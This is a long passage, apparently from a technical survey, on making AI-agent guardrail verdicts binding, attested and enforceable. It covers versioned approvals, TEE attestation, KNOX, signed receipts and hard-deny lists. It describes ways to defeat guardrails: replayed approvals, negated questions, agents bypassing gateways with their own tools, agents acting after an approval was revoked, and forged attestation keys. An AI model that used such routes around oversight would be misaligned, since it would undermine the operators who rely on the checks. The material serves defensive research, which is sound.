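As with a signed verdict, checking authenticity does not catch a reused answer, because Jev really did give it. An auditor who sees only the old exchange finds a sensible question, a valid credential and a correct "yes", and has no reason to object because the exchange does not include the later update to the record. Binding the answer to a version of the record exposes the reuse, because the old answer belongs to an earlier version.

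The policy check failed because the reversed question still contained every requirement of the policy. The check passed all 11 wrong decisions and rejected two legitimate questions. It caught the reversed wording in the 36-case follow-up, so its success depends on the phrasing. A rule that "yes" must mean approval addresses the error directly. An application that always asks about the same kind of permission can avoid the problem by using one fixed question.

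Comparing the extracted facts with the source stopped all six attacks but also rejected 3 of 36 faithful extractions (about 8%). When an extraction is rejected, Dong and colleagues recommend extracting the facts again or asking a person to review them, instead of refusing the request. The 36 inputs were versions of only 12 records, so the rate of false rejections could be quite different for other documents.

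Some of the perfect scores for legitimate inputs are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers corrected the full-record audit and the legitimate questions after finding defects in the first versions. In the follow-up, the three explicit checks stopped every attack, but the researchers didn't measure how many legitimate inputs those checks would have rejected.

### The end-to-end argument

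The study builds on a principle from computer network design. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered how to copy a file safely between two computers. The file can be damaged on a disk, in either computer's memory, by the copying software or on the network. Checking each packet on the network detects only the damage that happens there. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from disk, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's. Better network checks can reduce how often the file must be sent again, but they cannot replace this comparison.

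M.I.T.'s network used a checksum on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but the data had no protection inside a gateway. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data within its memory. The swaps damaged source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to find the errors by comparing them with old listings by hand.

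In the DICE application, a decision can be wrong even when the answer has a valid format, the response is authentic, and the answer is correct for the submitted question. Each of these properties covers only one step, as a checksum covers a single network hop. An end-to-end check tests whether the decision is right for the original record and policy.

Checking a decision is harder than checking a copied file. A correct copy is identical to the original, so a program can verify it by comparing checksums. A program that compared *y* with *y*\*(*x*, π) would first have to work out the correct decision, which is the task it gave to Jev. The DICE checks partly substitute for this by comparing the facts with the record, the question with the action, and the answer with the current request. Jev could not make these comparisons itself because it never receives the original record or the code that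 reads its answer.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and warn that designers must identify the end points carefully. In the credential example, the source record is one end point. If somebody had entered a false expiry date in that record, all the DICE checks would still pass.

### Which way "yes" points

The reversed question misleads the application only if the model's answer takes the negation into account. The LAYA models and VON mostly answer as if the phrase "Is it false that" were absent. Azizi and colleagues also tried adding a warning to pay attention to the negation, which changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

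A model that also ignored the word "withhold" would treat the reversed DICE question as one about granting permission and answer "no", so the program would correctly refuse. But the same model would usually give the wrong verdict on an honest developer's negated question, so the safest choice for these models is an affirmative question in which "yes" means approval.

Jev handles negation much better. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label they asked whether it was correct and, in a separate request, whether it was not. If *s* and *n* are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, they should satisfy

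$$
s + n = 1
$$

Jev's answers missed this by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between identical requests would explain. In 32 of the 480 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so a program using 0.5 as its threshold would have accepted both a statement and its opposite, or rejected both. The language model Qwen3.8-27B missed by 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from its first output token, and it answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs.

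Jev's inconsistencies occurred mostly in uncertain cases and leaned towards "yes", with an average sum of 1.054. If guardrail questions show the same lean, an application that treats "yes" as approval will allow slightly more borderline requests than one that treats it as refusal. The study did not test guardrail questions, as its items came from datasets on language inference and medical research.

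Some general-purpose language models tend instead to answer "no" however the question is worded. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), several models said "yes" to only 15% to 20% of questions about whether an action was wise, and almost as rarely when the wording was reversed (for example, to ask whether the action was a mistake). A guardrail that used the reversed wording with one of these models would allow most actions. A developer therefore needs to test the final wording of the question together with the code that reads the answer.

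### Approvals that outlive the facts

In DICE, an attacker brings back the old approval, but ordinary timing can have the same effect. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with two open sessions. The first session asks to write to a file and waits for approval. While it waits, the second gets its own approval and changes the same file. When the first approval comes through, the program checks the user, file path, operation and permission, all of which are still valid. It does not check whether the file has changed, so it overwrites the newer version.

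The researchers observed this in one live run. In a separate controlled test, tying each approval to the file version it was made for blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in vLLM, the program with the shared cache blocks described earlier. After an interrupted transfer, its index still listed unfinished blocks. A second customer's request matched those entries, and in all ten runs the model produced a correctly formatted tool call that named the first customer. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them. The match was based on the text of the request, without evidence that the stored data was complete.

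In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a secure system must check every access to every object. They advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by storing the result of a check, and to update stored results whenever someone's authority changes.

Current products still break this rule. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. OpenClaw, for example, ran an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, Cursor displayed a command without some of its arguments, and Claude Code used the latest code from a branch instead of the approved version of a plugin.

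The vendors have fixed all 17 problems. The advisories are better evidence than DICE that real products misapply approvals, but like DICE, they don't show how often this happens. They concern approvals by users and operators, not verdicts from typed decision models.

It would help if agents noticed such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which a service's owner withdrew an approval, or changed something the approval depended on, before the agent finished. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change.

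| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. The three most capable models almost always respected a notice, but only GPT regularly checked the status tool for changes. An agent's own checking therefore cannot replace a check by the service that carries out the action.

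*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) compares checks made in advance with checks made at each sensitive operation. The tests included revoked and expired permissions and changed policies. The advance checks rejected none of the 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. The later checks rejected all 112 and still allowed all 32 legitimate operations, half of them after the system had obtained fresh evidence. These were scripted local tests, so they don't show how well the method works in a large distributed service.

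### What an approval has to name

How well an approval is bound to a particular decision depends on how much of its meaning is explicit. Abadi and Needham (1994), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, recommend that a message's meaning depend only on its content. If the recipient has to infer part of the meaning from context, an attacker may be able to substitute one genuine message for another.

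One of their examples is a protocol for confirming that Alice is online. Bob sends her a random number, and she returns it encrypted with her key. A trusted server, which knows the key, decrypts the number and reports it to Bob. Because the report does not name Alice, an impostor can open two connections to Bob, one as Alice and one under the impostor's own name, and encrypt Alice's number with the impostor's key. The server correctly decrypts and reports the number, and Bob concludes that Alice is online. Putting the name in the report prevents this.

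A guardrail verdict that contains only "allow" does not identify the operation it permits. *Loopjacking* (2026), which concerns approvals by people, explains why adding an identifier for the tool call is not enough. Other code may replace the arguments stored under that identifier, so an approved email could go out with a different attachment. Just before the action, the enforcement point should therefore reconstruct the complete operation and compare it with what the person approved. It should also reject expired or revoked approvals and check the operation again under the current policy. Finally, it should mark the approval as used in the same step that releases the action, so that one approval cannot be used to send the same email repeatedly.

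Checking facts separately can lead to the wrong decision, even if each fact is authentic and current. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, a person gives approval 3 for a change to version 7 of a support ticket. After the ticket moves to version 8, somebody gives approval 4 for a change to that version and later revokes it. Approval 3 is never revoked. A program that looks for a live approval finds approval 3, and if it then looks for an approval for the current version, it finds approval 4. Both searches succeed, but there is no live approval for a change to version 8.

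Let *V*(*k*, *J*) mean that approval *J* meets requirement *k*. The faulty check and the correct one differ only in the order of two conditions:

$$
\forall k\;\exists J:\ V(k,J) \quad \text{(faulty)} \qquad\qquad \exists J\;\forall k:\ V(k,J) \quad \text{(correct)}
$$

In the correct version, a single approval must meet every requirement. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that this rules out mixing facts about different approvals, provided that the services issuing the facts are honest and never reuse an approval's identifier.

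Evidence can also belong to the right case without supporting the decision. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a system for assessing job interviews that checks whether each quotation used as evidence appears in the candidate's answer. Six of 648 assessments received a label for unverifiable or merely contextual evidence. The check reduced disagreements with the reference assessments only from nine to eight, because a genuine quotation can still be ambiguous or irrelevant to the rating. Binding a verdict to its request has the same limit, since it does not test whether the guardrail judged the request well.

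### What strict binding costs

The comparison takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that the check stops legitimate actions. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents reread the current policy before proposing an action, and a further check then compared policy versions. None of the 240 test runs ended in a wrong action, but only 83 of the 120 authorized actions went ahead.

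The amount of evidence tied to an approval also affects how often the approval has to be retried. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) uses one version number for all the evidence in a system. This is simple and conservative, but a change to an unrelated item can cancel a pending approval and force another attempt. Separate version numbers for each record would avoid many of these cancellations, but the designer would have to know which records each decision depends on.

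When a guardrail reads an agent's whole session history, it is difficult to choose what to bind the verdict to, because any part of the history may have influenced it. Binding the verdict to the whole history would be safe, but the history grows with every step. If the agent kept working while a person reviewed an escalated case, the approval would be out of date before it arrived. The program could pause the agent, or it could give the guardrail only the proposed action, the policy and a few named records, and bind the verdict to those. An attacker who could keep changing one of those records could still keep the approval from ever taking effect.

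## Proving that a guardrail ran and what it decided

Binding protects a company from stale and misdirected approvals if the company's own software checks them. This is not enough for the company's customers, because a company that holds the signing key can sign "allow" without running the guardrail. Attestation keeps that key in hardware, where the company cannot read it.

### Remote attestation, step by step

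A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud providers rent them out as "confidential computing". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE can keep even the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. It can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. Remote attestation is the procedure for producing and checking that statement. For a guardrail program *f*, the procedure has five steps.

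1. The TEE measures the code. While loading *f*, it computes a hash *m* of the program.
2. The program runs. It takes an input *x*, which the user knows, and sometimes a secret input *s*, and it returns an output *r*.
3. The program hashes the input and output together, which gives *h*.
4. The hardware signs *m* and *h* with its key *k*. The signed document σ goes to the user along with the output.
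5. The user verifies the document. The signature must lead back, through a chain of certificates, to the chip maker or cloud provider. The value *m* must match the hash of the published program, and *h* must match the hash of what the user sent and received.

$$
m = H(f) \qquad r = f(x,s) \qquad h = H(x,r) \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m,h)
$$

The user can rely on *h* only because *m* identifies the program that computed it. A different program could hash any input and output. *f* also has to be public, because the hash of unknown code would prove only that some code ran. The secret input can stay private because the user doesn't need it for the checks.

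### Proof-of-Guardrail

In March 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applied this procedure to agents that one person runs and others use, such as a chatbot on Telegram. The system treats the agent's developer as untrusted, because they might skip or alter the guardrail, but relies on the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

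The program *f* is a public wrapper that contains the guardrail and its settings. Everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls, passes through the wrapper. The developer's agent is the secret input, so its prompts stay private. A valid proof shows the user that this wrapper handled the agent's reply.

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification failed every time:

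| What they changed | Check that failed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Hash of the program | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | Hash of the input and reply | 100 of 100 |

Any correct use of hashes and signatures should give these scores. The scores show that the software works as designed, but not how well it would resist a developer trying to bypass it.

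The guard model ran outside the TEE, which limits what the proof covers. The wrapper sent each text over the internet to a commercial service that hosted Llama Guard 3. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper queried this service and handled the answer as published, but not which model weights produced the answer. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the researchers leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

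The Telegram version also leaves the question out of the hash, which covers only the reply. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. A developer could present the same reply and proof with a different question, and the proof would still be valid. Including *x* in the hash, as in the five steps above, prevents this.

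Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. The study reports an average of 34%, which matches the average of its two content safety measurements; the average of all four measurements is about 30%. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The averages add up to about 3.5 seconds for a reply with a content safety check, compared with 2.5 seconds outside the TEE.

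The machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent for about $7.50 a month. The larger machine was necessary because Amazon's trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, including a separate Linux kernel. The added cost would be much smaller for a company that already uses a machine of that size.

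### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

The researchers warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as a proof of safety. A guardrail's wrong decisions would also come with valid proofs. When the researchers tested Llama Guard 3 on real chat messages, it had an F1 score of 0.56 for unsafe content. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages and missed the other 46% (the fail-open rate), and 41% of its warnings were about safe messages.

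An attestation, like any signature, is as valid for an induced verdict as for a correct one. The measurement describes the program as the TEE loaded it, so it would not reveal a later bit flip.

Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also try out replies on a private copy until harmful ones pass. For example, the developer of a financial news agent could get false advice past the guardrail this way and then show readers the proof that the guardrail ran.

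The developer's agent is another risk, because the TEE doesn't measure it. An agent that could run commands inside the TEE might switch off the guardrail after the measurement without changing *m*. The researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of text prompts. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community considers good, since most people can't judge a guardrail from its source code.

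### KNOX: signing every verdict

Proof-of-Guardrail signs the reply, and the user has to infer from the signature that the guardrail allowed it. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (October 2026) presented a system that signs each verdict. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities observe an AI system before its release. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up these sandboxes. The authorities need evidence they can check without trusting the company, while the company wants to keep its model weights secret.

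KNOX runs a whole agent inside TEEs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip. A planner reads the user's request and writes a manifest, which lists the expected tool calls in order, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system), the privacy laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping. A separate model, the executor, then does the work, reading untrusted text as it goes. Before any tool runs, a monitor compares the proposed action with the manifest.

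Let *a* be the proposed action, *e* the call that the manifest expects at this point, and *G* the set of rules that apply to the action. The verdict *v* is "allow" if every rule in *G* holds and "block" otherwise. The monitor records the check in a log entry with hash ℓ and signs

$$
\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(a,\,e,\,G,\,v,\,\ell)\big)
$$

The tool runs only if *v* is "allow". KNOX creates the key *k* inside the TEE when it starts, and a hardware attestation ties this key to the measured code. A regulator who checks both can conclude that the measured monitor issued the verdict. KNOX also records a hash of the model's weights for every call, so a regulator could detect a substituted judge model.

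Individual signatures would not reveal a missing entry. A company could delete every "block" from the log, and the remaining entries would all be valid. KNOX therefore links the entries in a chain:

$$
c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, \ell_i)
$$

Here ‖ means joining values together. The hardware signs the last value of the chain once for the whole run, and removing, reordering or editing any entry changes that value.

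### How often KNOX was right

Three of KNOX's four kinds of rule are exact comparisons. For tool calls, the monitor checks whether the hash of the proposed action equals the hash of the expected one. The other two check the permitted system calls and the stopping conditions. The fourth kind, compliance with privacy law, requires judgement and is handled by a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model receives five facts about each disclosure: the sender, the recipient, the person the data concerns, the kind of data, and the grounds for sending it. For example, a hospital might comply with the law if it sends lab results to an insurer for payment, but might not if it sends them to a marketing firm.

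Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on simulated versions of 40 applications, such as Gmail and Slack, with three models as executors. The exact comparisons gave the right verdict every time. The judge did less well:

| Executor | Violations blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma as the executor, 18.2% of the violations received a signed "allow". All three rows used the same judge, so the difference probably comes from how each executor carried out the disclosures. The samples are small, since the researchers prepared 75 violations and 75 lawful disclosures and counted only those in which the executor actually sent protected data. Duddu and colleagues conclude that the monitor prevents any deviation, which is true of the exact comparisons but not of the judge.

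The judge can also return "not applicable", meaning that the law does not apply. KNOX blocks an action only if the judge returns "non-compliant", and calls for a manual check if it returns "not applicable". Unless that check happens before the action, "not applicable" has the same effect as "allow".

The monitor achieves perfect results for tool calls, but it also blocks harmless actions that differ from the plan in any detail. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where the authorities can learn something about the agent from the share of actions blocked. A company serving customers would find such blocking much harder to accept.

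A tool can also make system calls that the monitor does not detect. On 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the unauthorized calls, and limits in the operating system stopped the rest. However, the hardware attestation covers only the system's state at launch, and KNOX sets these limits later, for each request. A regulator can therefore verify which system calls the manifest permitted, but not that the operating system enforced the limits. Duddu and colleagues plan to add this verification.

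KNOX's logs and signatures added less than 1% to the running time. A hardware attestation takes about 4 milliseconds, and each further signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds. These figures aren't comparable with the 34% for Proof-of-Guardrail, because they apply to an agent that already runs in a TEE and exclude the time the judge takes to reach a verdict. Duddu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the overhead of the TEE itself is below 7%. Signing every verdict therefore adds very little running time once a company has moved its agent into a TEE.

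### A signed verdict, field by field

In KNOX, the monitor issues a verdict and acts on it in the same program. Many applications pass the verdict to another program, which may act on it later, so the signature has to cover more than it does in KNOX. In the following example, which uses invented values, an office agent tries to email a price list to a customer, and the guardrail allows it.

A signature on the word "allow" alone would fit any other action, including the email with customer records. The guardrail therefore signs six fields together:

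$$
\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(a),\ \pi,\ u,\ t,\ n,\ v\big)
$$

Before sending the email, the enforcement point checks the signature and compares each field with what it knows itself.

| Field | Value in the example | Alteration that the field exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, *v* | Allow | Something changes "refuse" to "allow" after signing |
| Action hash, *H*(*a*) | Hash of the recipient, text and attachments | The program replaces the price list with customer records |
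| Policy version, π | 12 | The guardrail applied version 11, which had no clause on outside addresses |
| Record version, *u* | Customer file, version 7 | The customer asked for no further emails after the verdict |
| Time, *t* | 10:42, valid for five minutes | The program keeps the approval and uses it a week later |
| One-time number, *n* | 48213 | The program sends the same email twice |

An approval needs both the time and the one-time number. If it had only the time, a program could send the email hundreds of times in five minutes. The number prevents this, but without the time, the enforcement point would have to store every number it had ever accepted. With both, it can delete a number once the approval has expired. The time limit also reduces the damage from changes that no record version reflects.

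If the policy text loses a clause on its way to the guardrail, the guardrail may still report the same version number. A signed verdict can reveal this induced error if it includes a hash that the guardrail computes from the text it read, because the enforcement point can compare that hash with the hash of the approved policy.

None of the six fields identifies the guardrail. The enforcement point identifies it from the key, provided an attestation ties the key to the measured code.

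### Fields in real formats

Two published designs have similar fields. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a product that checks agents' actions must do, including issuing a signed receipt for every action. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that decides on tool calls from a separate machine that the agent cannot access. Users sign each message they send to the agent. The gateway rejects messages with timestamps more than 300 seconds off and stores each message's one-time number to prevent reuse. The table compares the fields that the two designs and KNOX require.

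| Field | KNOX verdict | AARM receipt | aiAuthZ message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes | Tool, operation and parameters | Only the user's message |
| Policy | Rules applied | Policy matched, but not its version | No |
| Record version | No | Session history, but no record versions | No |
| Time | Only the position in the run | Yes | Yes |
| One-time number | Only the position in the run | No | Yes |
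| Verdict | Yes | Yes, with the reason | No |
| Person responsible | No | User, service, agent and role | User and session |

The gaps partly reflect different purposes. An AARM receipt also contains the action's outcome, so a program can complete it only after the action finishes. This suits an investigator reconstructing events, but an enforcement point needs something it can check before the action starts. Errico gives a specification without an implementation or measurements, so nobody can yet tell how much such receipts would slow an agent down.

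In aiAuthZ, a signature identifies the requester before the gateway makes a decision. The gateway also issues a receipt as a QR code, which people can forward or photograph. On average, 94% of these codes still verified after compression, resizing, cropping and similar handling, and none of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key passed.

The signed part of Kodathala's receipt contains only the user, the message number and a hash of the message. It proves that the user sent the message, but not that the gateway allowed a particular tool call, although Kodathala describes the receipt as proof that a person authorized an action. The gateway records its verdicts in a separate log, with the entries chained as in KNOX. Somebody with full control of the database could recompute the chain, so an operator has to keep a copy of its latest value elsewhere.

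In aiAuthZ, the same secret key creates and checks a signature, so anyone who can verify a message could also have forged it. That works between a user and a gateway that trust each other, but the signature can't prove to an outsider which of them created it. AARM instead requires signatures that anyone can check with a public key.

### Acting on the signature

A record made after an action can expose a violation, but Errico writes that detection afterwards "cannot prevent irreversible effects". AARM therefore requires a product to intercept each action before it runs. The product may not have a mode that skips the policy check. If it postpones a decision because it lacks information, and none arrives in time, it must refuse by default.

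Proof-of-Guardrail is only partly preventive. The user receives the proof with the reply and can check it before following any advice, but by then the agent may already have sent emails or changed files.

Signing a verdict also gives no protection if the enforcement point reads the word "allow" and ignores the signature. An agent may even be able to bypass the enforcement point. Kodathala tested two agent programs that had their own tools for running commands, handling files and browsing the web. When these tools were left on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

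Kodathala offers three remedies. A checking tool can warn operators about overlapping tools, and a restricted network can make the gateway the agent's only way out. The strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and access keys on the gateway, which uses them only for calls it has allowed. An agent that bypasses the gateway then cannot log in anywhere.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an enforcement point that uses the binding. It requires a one-time permission that names the exact action, an expiry time and a policy version. It rejects outdated versions and marks the permission as used before the tool runs. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 of them. The guarantee assumes that the machine running the enforcement point can be trusted.

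An outsider who doubts that the system acts on the verdict can ask for the measured program to include the enforcement point, as in KNOX. The hash then covers both the code that produces the verdict and the code that acts on it.

### When the signer is the suspect

Without protected hardware, a log's reliability depends largely on who signs it. Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that most monitoring products let the agent's own software write the log, so a compromised agent can leave out or invent entries. Several newer formats add signatures, but the signing key often belongs to the company that runs the agent.

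In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it. If an agent sends an email, for example, the mail service signs hashes of the request and the response, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. It then encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The company running the agent cannot forge the receipt, because it doesn't have the mail service's key.

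But Sello records actions, not the guardrail's verdicts. If the guardrail stops an email, the mail service never receives a call, so it signs nothing. Actions that involve no participating service also leave no receipt, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. Still, the owner could compare Sello's receipts with the guardrail's log. A receipt for an email that the guardrail never approved would show that something had bypassed the guardrail.

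Protected hardware can fail too. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD attestation reports using software alone. An operator with extracted attestation keys could sign a proof for a guardrail that never ran.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs are meant to withstand, and so do Duddu and colleagues, whose system uses Intel's technology. This exclusion is reasonable if the suspect rents a machine in a large provider's data centre, but much less so if the suspect owns the machine. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and found none adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Chuang and colleagues report that some services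 have begun to verify a machine's location as well as the code it runs.

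## Fixed rules that can overrule a learned verdict

An attestation can show that the right guardrail ran, but the guardrail's decision may still have been wrong. An operator can list actions that must never go ahead and have a few lines of ordinary code refuse them whatever the guardrail decides. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied this design in October in systems that decide who may read or change which records.

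Such systems traditionally apply written rules to attributes of a request, such as the user's department and the type of document. In the design studied, a learned classifier proposes to grant or refuse the request, and a fixed check runs after it. The check refuses any request on a hard-deny list and otherwise passes on the classifier's decision unchanged. For the office agent in the opening illustration, the list might cover any email that sends customer records outside the company.

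### Why the classifier cannot obtain a grant on the list

Let *H* be the set of requests on the list, *x* the true request, *x̂* the description of it that the check receives, and *L*(*x*) the classifier's decision. The final decision is

$$
F(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{refuse} & \text{if } \hat{x} \in H \\
L(x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Take any request *x* in *H*. Three assumptions lead to a refusal.

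1. The check runs on every request and nothing alters its result, so *F*(*x*) determines what happens.
2. The attributes that the check reads are accurate, so *x̂* is in *H* as well.
3. The check's code is correct, so it returns "refuse".

This argument does not depend on the classifier's decision, so the request would fail even if an attacker misled the classifier, flipped bits in its weights or overwrote its verdict.

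The guarantee covers only requests on the list. For any other request, *F*(*x*) equals *L*(*x*), so the check changes nothing. On a synthetic policy, the classifier granted 27.6% of the prohibited requests missing from the list, with or without the check.

Accurate attributes are the hardest of the three assumptions to secure. Let ε be the share of requests on the list that the check fails to recognize because their attributes are wrong or missing. Then

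$$
\varepsilon = P(\hat{x} \notin H \mid x \in H)
\qquad
P(F(x)=\text{grant} \mid x \in H) \le \varepsilon
$$

The two sides are equal if the classifier grants every request that the check fails to recognize. In a simulation with missing attributes, ε was 59.8%. An uncompromised classifier granted 2.8% of the requests on the list, while one under an attacker's control granted 59.8%. The size of ε depends on which faults the researchers chose to simulate. An operator can reduce it by accepting only attributes that a trusted source attests and by refusing requests with missing attributes, though the second measure would cause some fail-closed errors.

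### Errors in the list

The guarantee doesn't show that the list is right. A person usually writes the list from a description of the policy. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati audited this step on five public policies, the largest covering 794,250 possible requests. One researcher wrote hard-deny clauses from the plain-language descriptions, as did three Claude models that were given neither the formal rules nor the results. A program then compared each clause with every possible request. A clause is unsound if it covers a request that the policy permits.

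The table counts clauses based on an explicit restriction, such as "only members of this group may do that". These clauses all come from two of the policies, E-Document and Workforce. The last two columns show how many permitted requests each writer's complete, unchecked list would refuse.

| Writer | Unsound clauses | Permitted requests refused, E-Document | Permitted requests refused, Workforce |
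|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 (70%) | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 70.2% | 78.0% |

The errors occur because "only" in a policy description usually applies to one section, while any rule in the policy can permit a request. For example, E-Document's description restricts invoices to the sales department, but another rule lets a bank's auditors read them. All four writers produced a clause that would have denied the auditors access. In 97% of the cases where a clause covered a permitted request, a different rule had granted that request.

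Unsound clauses cause wrong refusals, which are easy to overlook because they look like caution. A clause can also cover nothing, as 12 of the models' 113 clauses did. When the researchers deliberately wrote clauses with the description's informal names instead of the system's own, none matched any request. An operator with such a list would believe that the check prohibits certain actions that it actually leaves to the classifier.

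Checking a list exhaustively takes little time. The program built all 600,000 requests for E-Document in under half a second. Random testing is a poor substitute. If a clause wrongly refused 400 of those requests, a random test of 1,000 would miss the error about half the time.

The researchers then put the check behind a trained classifier. On E-Document, they compared the researcher's clauses that had passed the audit with the complete, unchecked list:

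| Hard-deny list | Fail-open rate | Fail-closed rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| Audited | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Unchecked | 8.0% | 53.8% |

Without the check, the classifier granted 41.5% of the requests on the audited list. The check blocked all of these, but the list covered only 4.2% of possible requests, so the overall fail-open rate barely changed. The unchecked list produces far fewer fail-open errors, but it also refuses more than half of all legitimate requests, which measuring only fail-open errors would miss.

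The rates of unsound clauses come from two policies, and the three models share a provider, so they may not apply to other policies or to human policy writers generally. The audit also needs a complete formal policy to compare the clauses with, so a company that uses a learned guardrail because it lacks one would have to review its list another way.

### Always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify

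A check with the power to stop any action is called a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) takes the requirements for one from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must run on every access, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify. A learned guardrail can meet the first two requirements, but nobody can verify a model with billions of parameters by reading it. A short fixed check can meet all three. The audit shows that somebody also has to verify the list, because correct code will still enforce a wrong list.

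Chinaei's own monitor, ARM, has about 910 lines of code and runs in a separate process from the agent's language model. Each tool call passes through four layers. One applies fixed limits, for example on sensitive file paths and text that looks like a password or access key. Another traces where the data in the call came from. A third applies restrictions derived from the tool's description, and the other applies rules written by the operator. A refusal by any layer is final. Together they take less than a millisecond. ARM can meet the first requirement only if the operator routes every tool call through it.

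A refusal can reveal information. If ARM stops an agent from reading a protected file, the agent may infer that the file exists and email that fact to an attacker. The email contains no data from the file, so a system that tracks only successful reads would not flag it. ARM therefore treats the next tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by the refusal, and refuses that call too.

In three hand-built scenarios, including this one, ARM stopped the attack and a simpler monitor missed it. Chinaei did not measure how many harmless calls ARM refuses, but concedes that it will refuse some only because they follow a refusal. The published rule may be even stricter. Taken literally, it would also block the third call, because the second call was refused too, and an attacker who could provoke one refusal might halt the agent.

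### A policy written before the agent reads anything untrusted

A fixed list applies to every task, but the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. Sending money is appropriate if the user asked the AI to pay a refund, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task, based only on the user's request and the tool documentation. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy.

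The policy can refer to data that the agent hasn't found yet. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, the policy can require the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then allow a payment only to Acme and only for an amount on that list. An attacker who can alter an invoice may influence the amount, but the policy still requires the payment to go to Acme.

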